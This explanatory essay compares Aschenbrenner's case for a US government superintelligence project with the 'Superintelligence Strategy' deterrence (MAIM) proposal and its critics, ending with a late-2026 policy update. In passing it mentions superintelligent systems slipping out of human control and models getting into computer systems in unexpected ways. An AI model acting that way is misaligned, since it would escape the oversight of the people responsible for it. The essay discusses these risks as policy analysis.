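# Aschenbrenner's government AGI project and the Superintelligence Strategy case for deterrence

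## Background and Aschenbrenner's case for a government AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any cognitive job a human can. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AGI could do AI research. A company with such a system could run millions of copies at once and have each generation design the next. The very fast rise in ability that might result is called an intelligence explosion.

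Two opposed proposals for US policy start from this prospect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in June 2024 that the US government would take charge of the effort to build superintelligence before China, and argued that it should. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in March 2025 that rivals would sabotage such a project, and that fear of sabotage could keep every state from attempting one.

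Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He released "Situational Awareness", a book-length manuscript, on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). He now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI, so he has a financial stake in how the technology develops. A profile in Fortune (2025) put the fund's size at $1.5 billion and compared the essay's purpose to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert the US elite to the Soviet threat.

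Five months later, on 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress its annual report. The commission can only advise Congress, and its subject is the security side of trade with China. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as MeriTalk reported. (The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.) The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, and wanted the Pentagon to help give the project priority. It is unclear whether Aschenbrenner's essay influenced the commissioners, but *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such an effort, credits the essay with bringing into the mainstream an idea that Silicon Valley had discussed for years.

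"Superintelligence Strategy", by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, followed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue against a Manhattan Project for AGI, but they share Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others.

### From a research lead to military dominance

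Aschenbrenner bases that starting point on what superintelligence would do for weapons research. In *Situational Awareness* he supposes that whoever builds it will have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best human ones, working day and night. They could make a century of progress in military technology in less than ten years. Robots would meanwhile take over physical labor, the leading country's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and its factories could produce billions of drones. A country that built superintelligence slightly before its rivals would therefore end up with far more advanced technology.

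Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a long technological lead can be. He estimates that the US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, though attackers normally want three to five times the defenders' numbers against entrenched positions. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

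The Gulf War comparison is a good example of better equipment beating equal numbers, but it fits a lead in superintelligence less well. The coalition had already built its guided bombs and night sights in quantity and trained people to use them, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. A country two years ahead on superintelligence would start with designs. To turn them into an army, it would need Aschenbrenner's second explosion, the industrial one, which depends on mines, power plants and machine tools as well as ideas. He does suggest that the first superintelligences might be able to bypass this buildup by shutting down an enemy's forces through hacking alone.

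Nuclear weapons are harder to overcome, because even a state that would lose any conventional war can threaten to destroy its enemy's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Millions of stealthy, mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and disable the weapons. Factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile launched. The leading state could then disarm its rival without significant casualties of its own.

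Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War doesn't show that a technological lead could disarm a nuclear state. Every step in Aschenbrenner's sequence depends on technology that nobody had built when he wrote, and the steps have to work together on the first attempt, since a few surviving submarines could still kill millions. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but argues that a decisive advantage needs no "godlike advances". That is plausible for conventional war, but it is a much bolder claim about a disarming nuclear strike. The rest of his case depends on that claim, because if a nuclear arsenal would still protect the state that came second, losing the race would be bad but survivable.

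Aschenbrenner's case also depends on there being a race with China. He argued that China could still compete, although many people in mid-2024 thought US export controls on chips had prevented this. China could already make 7-nanometer chips, the same scale as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that the performance per dollar of Huawei's version was only two to three times worse than that of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He expected electricity to be the main constraint on the largest computing clusters, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. China lacked the algorithms, which he expected to give Western labs an advantage equivalent to having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but he thought China could steal them.

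### Why private companies could not do it

Aschenbrenner wants the state involved mainly because of the risk of theft. An AI system consists of its model weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights has the system. In *The Project*, the chapter of his essay that sets out the forecast, he argues that no private company could protect its weights if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. Proper protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work inside secure government facilities, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and guards for the data centers. Only a government can provide much of this, and he considers that sufficient reason for state involvement. *America's Superintelligence Project* supports his account of the threat, concluding that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American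 frontier lab.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a private company should not command superintelligence. If superintelligence is at first the most powerful weapon in existence, a company that owns it has a private army. He thinks the head of such a company could overthrow the government without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. Democracies long ago decided that elected governments should control the military. He writes that courts, laws and officers' habit of refusing illegal orders have restrained the US government for more than two centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test. He is presumably referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but Altman returned within days.

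Officers who refuse illegal orders can check the government only as long as it needs officers, a problem Aschenbrenner does not address. In his chapter on China, he warns that a dictator with robot soldiers and police would never again have to fear a coup or a popular revolt, because the machines would obey perfectly. An American president in charge of The Project would have the same machines. Courts and Congress would remain, but they too depend on people to carry out their decisions. The old institutions may well be safer than a company's chief executive, and still be much weaker than they were when they earned their reputation.

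Aschenbrenner also wants the government to make the key safety decisions. Competition could push all the labs to rush through an intelligence explosion even if most would prefer to slow down. He does not think regulation can fix this, because he expects a year in which the situation changes every week. In one scenario he imagines, tests of whether the newest system is under control have come back ambiguous, and a three-month delay would help to settle the matter. But according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the weights and begun an intelligence explosion of its own. He wants the person who decides what to do to have public authority and access to the intelligence. He has no confidence that a government project would handle the decision well, and claims only that leaving it to startups comes close to "praying for the best".

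Finally, Aschenbrenner wants the government to bring Western talent and chips together and defend the data centers against sabotage or attack. He also wants it to get far enough ahead that it can use some of its lead time to work on safety and then offer China a deal.

These reasons make a strong case against leaving the labs alone, but a weaker one for merging them. The government could address much of the security concern by posting guards and vetting staff at separate companies, as it does at defense contractors. The argument for a single project depends more on safety decisions, because only labs under common direction can agree to slow down without each fearing that the others will not.

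### What The Project would look like

In Aschenbrenner's timetable, the mood in Washington turns somber around 2026 or 2027, after AI does something frightening, such as helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself. Officials begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The project is running by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site while contractors build a trillion-dollar computing cluster. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

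Aschenbrenner says that The Project might be literal nationalization but need not be. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with cloud companies, AI labs and the government in a joint venture that the labs join more or less voluntarily. Private firms may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so he argues that his version would be unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction. Civilian uses would return to the market once the danger had passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the Air Force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Some readers have nonetheless taken this for a plan to seize the industry, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a critical reading of the essay, describes it as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. The critic is right to the extent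 that a state-directed venture on a guarded site, with every leading lab inside it, would leave its members little independence on the questions that matter.

Congress would have to appropriate trillions of dollars. Neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the original Manhattan Project. To avoid repeating that secrecy, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Abroad, he hopes for two circles of partners. The inner circle would be an alliance of democracies that builds superintelligence together, modeled on the secret wartime agreement in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. He names Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries. The outer circle would include other states, including non-democracies, which would receive a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own superintelligence projects.

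Aschenbrenner both predicts a government AGI project and argues for one. He says his main claim, that the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it, is "not normative, but descriptive." But in the same chapter he calls The Project the only sane option and urges the government to start early so that it has a couple of years to fix security and build a working organization. The two views are consistent, but they need different evidence. Whether the government starts such a project would test his prediction, but it wouldn't settle whether the policy is wise.

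### Whether it is inevitable

The forecast relies heavily on the precedent of the atomic bomb, which is an unusual case. Electricity, steel, explosives and jet engines all became essential to military power, but no government gathered the engineers behind any of them at a secret site. Armies bought what they needed from a mostly open industry and kept secret only the last few steps of turning a general product into a particular weapon. If AGI is a general input like electricity, which thousands of firms combine with their own tools and data, the state can guard AGI's military applications and leave the rest alone. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise objects that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

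Aschenbrenner answers that AGI should be classed with nuclear weapons, not with the internet. He notes that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, but the weapons came first. His point about theft supports his case better than this analogy does. A spy who steals a superintelligence's weights needs only enough chips to run it and can then ask it to design a weapon, while a spy who steals the plans of a power station still has to build the station and then a weapon that runs on it. On this view, most of the danger lies in the general-purpose system, so guarding only the last steps toward a weapon would fail.

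Another doubt is that Washington may be too slow or too divided to do anything on this scale. Aschenbrenner concedes that it can be slow. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for research on the chain reaction, and the money took months to arrive. A full effort to build the bomb began only in December 1941. But in the spring of 2020, US officials went from playing down Covid to closing the country within weeks, and Congress voted to spend more than a tenth of national income. Aschenbrenner expects the response to AI to be similarly late, crude and enormous. He says the federal government would of course step in if a lab built true superintelligence tomorrow.

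That last claim is hard to dispute, but stepping in could mean many things. Officials might demand a say in decisions in return for help with security, or threaten a company that ignored their advice. Neither would require a merger, a secret site or trillions from Congress. Aschenbrenner allows for this when he writes that superintelligence will be a government project "in some form". His forecast therefore has a weak version, in which national security officials become closely involved with the leading labs, and a strong version, in which the labs merge into a state-directed effort. His arguments for inevitability support the weak version well, but his dates and his hopes for safety depend on the strong one.

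### The forecast in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a merged or government-run project to build frontier AI. The strong version of Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true, since the period it covers starts about now and runs through 2028. A secret project is conceivable, given the precedent, but it would be hard to hide several hundred well-known researchers leaving for a guarded site.

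The government program that sounds most like The Project is the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025. Officials have compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). It has a different purpose, though, which is to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade under the Department of Energy's leadership, as Zhang (2026) explained in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that links supercomputers, laboratories, datasets and AI systems.

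Genesis also spreads its money and people widely. Federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it by July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. That is a large sum for science but tiny compared with the trillions Aschenbrenner describes. That month, the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as fusion, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19, by Huxiu's count. The total had reached 297 by October, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Genesis gives scientists AI to work with, but it does not bring the leading labs together to build superintelligence.

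Aschenbrenner was more accurate about the events he expected to come first. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, including large technology companies and banks, and in June it admitted another 150 organizations, according to Fortune (2026). In May, Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*, published a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The institute called Mythos a wake-up call and warned of the havoc it could have caused on the internet. The episode is close to the frightening demonstration in Aschenbrenner's timetable. President Trump then signed an order that gives the government 30 days to review powerful models before release. A draft had proposed 90 days, and PPC Land reported that Trump had put off signing it after industry objected. A government about to take over the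 labs would probably not have accepted the shorter review.

In September 2026 the administration adopted Aschenbrenner's term "superintelligence" but used it more broadly. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI of every kind, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day, so the accord is an agreement about the AI they already make.

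The accord is voluntary and at first had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each must also announce by then how it will introduce technical controls, including some to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

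These terms assume that the companies will stay separate, each with its own board and auditor. The weak version of the forecast has more support, since the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the government's AI task force. But at the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding. Binding commitments would turn the accord into regulation of private firms, which Aschenbrenner expected to be too slow for an intelligence explosion.

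## The Superintelligence Strategy case against a Manhattan Project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with Aschenbrenner that governments will have to treat superintelligence as a matter of national security. He wants the United States to win the race to build it and then bargain, but they think China would sabotage the project before it could finish.

Hendrycks is known in AI research for tests of what models can do, including the widely used MMLU exam. When the paper came out, he was advising Elon Musk's xAI and Wang's Scale AI, according to No Priors' *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence* (2025). Schmidt and Wang had defense businesses. Schmidt's White Stork was developing autonomous drones, and Scale signed a Pentagon contract the week the paper came out for AI agents to help plan military operations, as Gizmodo's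 *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* reported.

Wang left Scale about three months later to lead AI at Meta, in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The move is largely consistent with the paper, which objects to a state's bid for dominance and expects companies to keep competing. But a foreign government might fear a superintelligence owned by Meta as much as one owned by the Pentagon.

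### Three strategies the paper rejects

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three other approaches before offering its own. Under the hands-off strategy, the government would place no restrictions on AI developers and would let companies sell chips to any buyer and publish their model weights. The paper doesn't consider this a serious security policy, since it would give rivals and terrorists whatever American companies had.

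Under a voluntary moratorium, developers would stop work either immediately or when tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as hacking. But armed forces want those abilities. Without a way to verify that work had stopped, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty for much the same reason. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his essay's chapter on China, he argues that a country could gain so much by secretly breaking an agreement that no agreement would last.

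The monopoly strategy would put the most advanced AI under the control of a single project. That project could be an international consortium, but "Superintelligence Strategy" concentrates on a US Manhattan Project, which has more support in Washington. The paper describes a desert compound where the government gathers chips and leading researchers to build superintelligence and dominate every other state. It calls such dominance a strategic monopoly.

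One objection is that satellites could easily find the site and an enemy could attack it. Hendrycks told the Lawfare podcast's Kevin Frazier in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025) that nobody could hide a trillion-dollar datacenter, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

The project would also struggle to find staff it could trust. Hendrycks told Frazier that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at every leading American lab. He said Beijing could put pressure on them through relatives in China, though he was not accusing them of spying. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a 2025 post about the paper, Hendrycks added that many other researchers would fail to get a security clearance. A project that excluded all these people would lose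 much of the talent it needed to stay ahead.

The original Manhattan Project had a similar problem. It relied heavily on foreign-born scientists, and some of its staff spied for Moscow. The United States built the bomb anyway, but the spies helped the Soviet Union test its own only four years later. On that precedent, infiltration would be more likely to shorten an American lead than to stop the project. But spies could also sabotage an AI project, which might be easier than stealing from it.

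The third objection matters most. Superintelligence Strategy argues that China would not wait for the United States either to dominate it or to lose control of a system that endangered everyone. The paper says a Manhattan Project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce", even though the project's announced purpose would give them strong reason to attack it.

### How the deterrence argument works

Superintelligence Strategy starts its alternative from the claim that great powers can already stop one another from gaining a monopoly. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers hold back because any attack would bring retaliation in kind.

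The argument begins with the danger of a rival building superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system, which could endanger every country, or keep control and use it against its enemies. The examples of the second danger that Hendrycks gave Frazier closely resemble Aschenbrenner's account of how superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. A government needs to accept only one of these dangers to be concerned. As a commenter on Hendrycks's post noted, officials who think AI is easy to control would still have reason to fear an enemy who had superintelligence.

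The next premise is that states can disable a rival's AI project. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly hostile steps that runs from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on datacenters to wider conflict. The paper calls an attack meant to disable an AI project a maiming attack, and suggests that states would probably not need missiles to carry one out. Burying the datacenters would add years and enormous cost, and would not protect them from hackers or disloyal staff.

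The report *America's Superintelligence Project* gives this premise some independent support. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an attack on the right component could shut down a datacenter for months or longer, because China makes many of the critical parts and the waiting lists for them are long. *America's Superintelligence Project* takes no position on whether the United States should have a national project, but it treats this weakness as something to fix before starting one.

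Superintelligence Strategy concludes from these premises that rivals will disable any bid for a monopoly. For that to happen, a government must not only be able to disable the project but also prefer the risk of attacking a nuclear power to the risk of waiting, perhaps on uncertain intelligence about how close the project was to success. The paper argues that a government would choose to attack because it would believe its survival was at stake.

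The last step in the argument is that states foresee all this and do not make the attempt. They need no treaty, as long as each side knows the other is ready to act. States would still compete over AI in other ways, and Hendrycks mentioned robotics, chips and drones to Frazier. He also left room for superintelligence much later, if countries developed it together or clearly shared the benefits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, describes the aim as delaying superintelligence until the world is ready for it.

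The comparison with MAD is loose, and Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym largely as an allusion. Both involve mutual vulnerability, but a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening terrible retaliation, which strategists call deterrence by punishment, whereas MAIM works by making the forbidden project fail, which they call deterrence by denial. Defying the threat is much less dangerous under MAIM, because a country can rebuild a lost datacenter and try again, as it could not after losing its cities. Mistakes would also do less harm. A state that misread its rival's intentions might destroy some expensive computers, but few people would die unless the conflict then escalated.

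### Keeping the standoff stable

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the default condition between AI powers, but says states will have to work to keep it stable. It recommends that governments make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a datacenter for the start of a general war. It also recommends building large datacenters far from cities. Hendrycks compared this to the superpowers' shift in nuclear planning from targeting each other's populations to targeting military bases.

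Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from a datacenter that runs ordinary commercial services. The authors cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. A state could use its ability to attack as leverage to demand such openness. In his post, Hendrycks suggests that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied, so no secrets would leak. He presents this as a technology that researchers still have to develop.

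Superintelligence Strategy makes the surprising recommendation that states not harden their datacenters against attack. It models this on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses. Because both sides stayed vulnerable, neither could expect to strike first and survive the reply. Similarly, a datacenter that no rival could reach would make a bid for monopoly possible, so a rival might attack it during construction.

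The analogy is weaker in practice. Interceptors and large radars are specialized military equipment that satellites can count, while much of what protects a datacenter from a foreign state also protects it from criminals. Hendrycks's answer is that labs should reach level three or four on a common five-level security scale, enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. He considers level five, which is meant to stop a superpower, much harder to reach and less important.

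Aschenbrenner would find this intolerable. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that every intelligence agency will treat AI as its top priority and do whatever it takes to infiltrate the labs. Hendrycks, by contrast, told Frazier that near-perfect secrecy would make the situation less stable, because rivals who can see a project are less likely to panic about it.

Both have a point, but openness creates a problem that the paper's nuclear precedents don't cover. Unlike a missile inspector, a spy with enough access to an AI project could steal the system itself by copying the model weights. A state might then steal a rival's system and race ahead with it instead of sabotaging it. In theory the victim could threaten to sabotage the thief in turn, but it would first have to discover the theft and find out where the copy was running.

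### The rest of the strategy and its reception

Deterrence is one of the paper's three parts. The second, nonproliferation, deals with terrorists, because threats of sabotage would not restrain them. Superintelligence Strategy calls for governments to track advanced chips as they track nuclear material, and for labs to guard their model weights. AI companies would also block dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order screen out the sequences of known pathogens.

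The third part, competitiveness, is about staying strong without seeking a monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States adopt AI-enabled weapons and make more advanced chips at home, in case a war cuts off supplies from Taiwan. It also proposes laws for AI agents and measures to limit the political damage if automation puts many people out of work.

Press coverage in March 2025 focused on the paper's warning. In *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, Nolan (2025) presented the paper as a call for caution and international cooperation while Washington was moving in the opposite direction. The Trump administration had recently announced the $500 billion Stargate investment in AI infrastructure, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had just said the country was at the start of a new Manhattan Project.

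Gizmodo was more hostile. It doubted that superintelligence was coming soon, because the models of the day made so many mistakes, and it expected the paper to have little influence on President Trump. It also suggested that Schmidt and Wang were describing a danger in order to sell governments the remedy. That suspicion is reasonable for the paper's section on competitiveness, since both men had military products to sell. It explains their main argument less well, because a Manhattan Project would presumably have needed contractors like Scale. Gizmodo also reported that the two wanted countries to go slow on AI and avoid an arms race in killing machines, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's advice to adopt AI-enabled weapons.

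### How well the criticism fits Aschenbrenner

Superintelligence Strategy names the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in its passage against a monopoly. It cites Aschenbrenner only in an appendix of questions and answers, as an example of "aggressive calls to seize strategic monopoly".

Even so, the project *Superintelligence Strategy* describes looks more like Aschenbrenner's than the commission's. The commission proposed a race to AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner wrote about superintelligence and complete dominance over countries without it. The desert compound also recalls his chapter *The Project*, which ends with the line "See you in the desert, friends." Hendrycks repeated details from that chapter when he spoke to Frazier about missing researchers and a trillion-dollar datacenter in the desert. Aschenbrenner's name came up in a later interview with Hendrycks, as the advocate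 of a Manhattan Project to beat China, according to *Superintelligence Strategy (Dan Hendrycks)* (2025), a set of notes on the conversation.

Aschenbrenner could fairly object to the word "monopoly". He wants his alliance of democracies, once it is clearly winning, to promise China that it won't interfere in its affairs and will share the peaceful benefits. But the alliance could still disarm China if it chose to, so Chinese leaders would have to rely on American goodwill. Superintelligence Strategy bases its argument on what those leaders would fear, not on what Washington intended.

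The objection that satellites would spot the site matters less to Aschenbrenner's plan, because he wants to keep the weights and algorithms secret but does not need to hide the project's existence. Visibility is a problem only because it makes the site easier to attack.

Aschenbrenner did not assume that rivals would acquiesce, although *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that a Manhattan Project rests on that assumption. Nine months before the paper appeared, he warned in *The Free World Must Prevail* that countries would have a "big incentive" to disable enemy superintelligence clusters before someone pulled permanently ahead. He expected strong temptations to strike first, and one purpose of his proposed deal with China was to avoid last-ditch attempts at sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar prediction about rivals but concludes that the United States should not attempt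 such a project, while he concludes that it should defend its clusters and keep going.

The two proposals also differ in timing. Aschenbrenner's deal comes when the United States is clearly about to win, which is when China would have the most to gain from a desperate attack. If Superintelligence Strategy is right that rivals will act well before then, the offer would come too late. The United States could make the offer earlier, but China would have less reason to accept while it still thought it could catch up.

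Hendrycks has since added an objection that doesn't depend on sabotage. In the interview with Frazier, he said that competition between the United States and China had become much closer since 2024, so Washington could no longer count on a substantial lead. This challenges Aschenbrenner's plan more directly, because the plan needs a lead large enough that the United States can give up part of it to work on safety.

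*Superintelligence Strategy*, like Aschenbrenner, also mixes prediction with advice. It says that MAIM is the default, then lists what states must do to maintain it. The moderator who featured Hendrycks's post on the forum LessWrong complained that both texts present what their authors want as inevitable. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an online essay, separates the prediction that states will sabotage rival projects from the advice to encourage sabotage. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he did not think Beijing was considering such a strategy as of March 2025.

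Aschenbrenner does not seem to have replied to the paper in public. The closest thing to a reply is his view, reported in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, that the United States should use nuclear deterrence to prevent strikes on its datacenters. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that each side leave its datacenters exposed, whereas he would give American datacenters the same protection as American cities. A nuclear threat might well deter a missile attack, but it is much less believable as a response to a failed training run that may or may not have been sabotaged. The lower rungs of the escalation ladder consist of attacks of that kind.

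## Whether the threat of sabotage would stop a national project

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviewed the debate in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* in December 2025. He argued that sabotage would hold back an American project only if three predictions came true. China would have to expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. It would then have to attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Finally, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gave the first prediction a 70% chance and each of the others 60%, assuming the earlier ones held, which makes about 25% for all three.

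These are one person's rough guesses, and the 25% covers any delay of six months or more, so he presumably thinks a permanent halt is less likely. Much also depends on the kind of attack. A commenter on the review put the chance of low-level Chinese sabotage at 95% and of direct strikes at 20%.

Three months before the review, Hendrycks and his Center for AI Safety colleague Adam Khoja had published *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to the main critics of MAIM.

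### Whether rivals would see it coming

To sabotage a project in time, a rival has to know roughly how far along it is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that intelligence agencies could tell. They can count chips and datacenters, but progress also depends on algorithms and training methods, which outsiders can't easily see. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American labs had on their best models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

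An agency might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and set off a pointless attack. Or it might miss a new design and react too late. Arnold adds that governments would spread false information about their progress. In his worst case, each side expects the other to attack on suspicion and so attacks first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a similar warning about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" from an earlier critique he wrote with two colleagues at the think tank RAND.

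Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would be nervous about each other's AI even without MAIM, and that inspections and regular talks would reduce that nervousness. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that a rival could time its attack well.

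The size of a national project is a better argument for deterrence. Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, and everyone they asked agreed that a project's demand for electricity would reveal it. Intelligence specialists told them that spreading the project over several states wouldn't work either, because enemies could too easily attack the links between sites. China would therefore know about the project from the start but might not know how close it was to success. That would encourage China to attack early, when the evidence of danger was weakest and the United States had the most time to recover.

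### Where the red line would be

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the risk of losing control of AI. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, compares MAIM with seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of the conditions concern the red line, the threshold that would trigger a response. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to see it cross, and both sides must know where the line is.

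Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research and development and each generation designs the next. Abecassis thinks that is far too late, because a recursion might produce a decisive weapon before rivals could respond. A recursion also has no clear beginning, since AI takes over research bit by bit, and no single step looks worth a war. An earlier line, such as a ban on systems that could automate AI research, might also cover ordinary programming assistants, because models tend to improve at many things at once.

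Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no enemy has shut down the US power grid. If talks failed to make the line clear, early and limited sabotage would show a state that it had gone too far.

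They are right that a vague threat can deter. Delaney's example is Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Their commanders don't know exactly what would get the aircraft shot down, but they are careful anyway. In both examples, though, the event is easy to see, and only the size of the response is uncertain. A lab could begin a recursion without any rival noticing.

The nuclear example also counts against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the same American threat would apply to a Chinese cyberattack on an AI project. If that threat has deterred attacks on the power grid, it might also deter sabotage of the project.

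Inspections would make a red line easier to monitor, but Abecassis thinks the plan for getting them is circular. Under MAIM, states could threaten sabotage to make a rival accept inspectors, but without inspectors they can't tell when sabotage is justified. He thinks they would have to threaten a broader set of targets, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja don't address this directly. One possible answer is to make refusing inspections a red line, since everyone could see a refusal. But a state that attacked in response to a refusal would still risk a war over a harmless datacenter.

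### Whether an attack would happen, and would work

Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotaging an AI project is much less certain to succeed than nuclear retaliation, which would almost certainly devastate an attacker. The project's owner could rebuild a datacenter or move the work elsewhere, and Abecassis notes that developers could also go back to the last good version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but neither stopped.

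Missiles would do more damage than covert attacks, but using them would be far more dangerous. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that the United States probably couldn't tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead. The most serious weakness in the case for MAIM is therefore that China would have to choose between covert attacks that might only cause delay and open attacks that could start a nuclear war.

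The single project Aschenbrenner wants would be easier to sabotage than today's scattered AI industry, because an attacker might have to hit only a few sites instead of hundreds.

Wildeford and Delaney also worry that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. A government would hesitate to spend a fortune on a project that somebody was likely to wreck. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to serve as a warning, and an anonymous attack is a poor warning because engineers might blame the failed training run on a software bug and not learn that they had crossed a red line.

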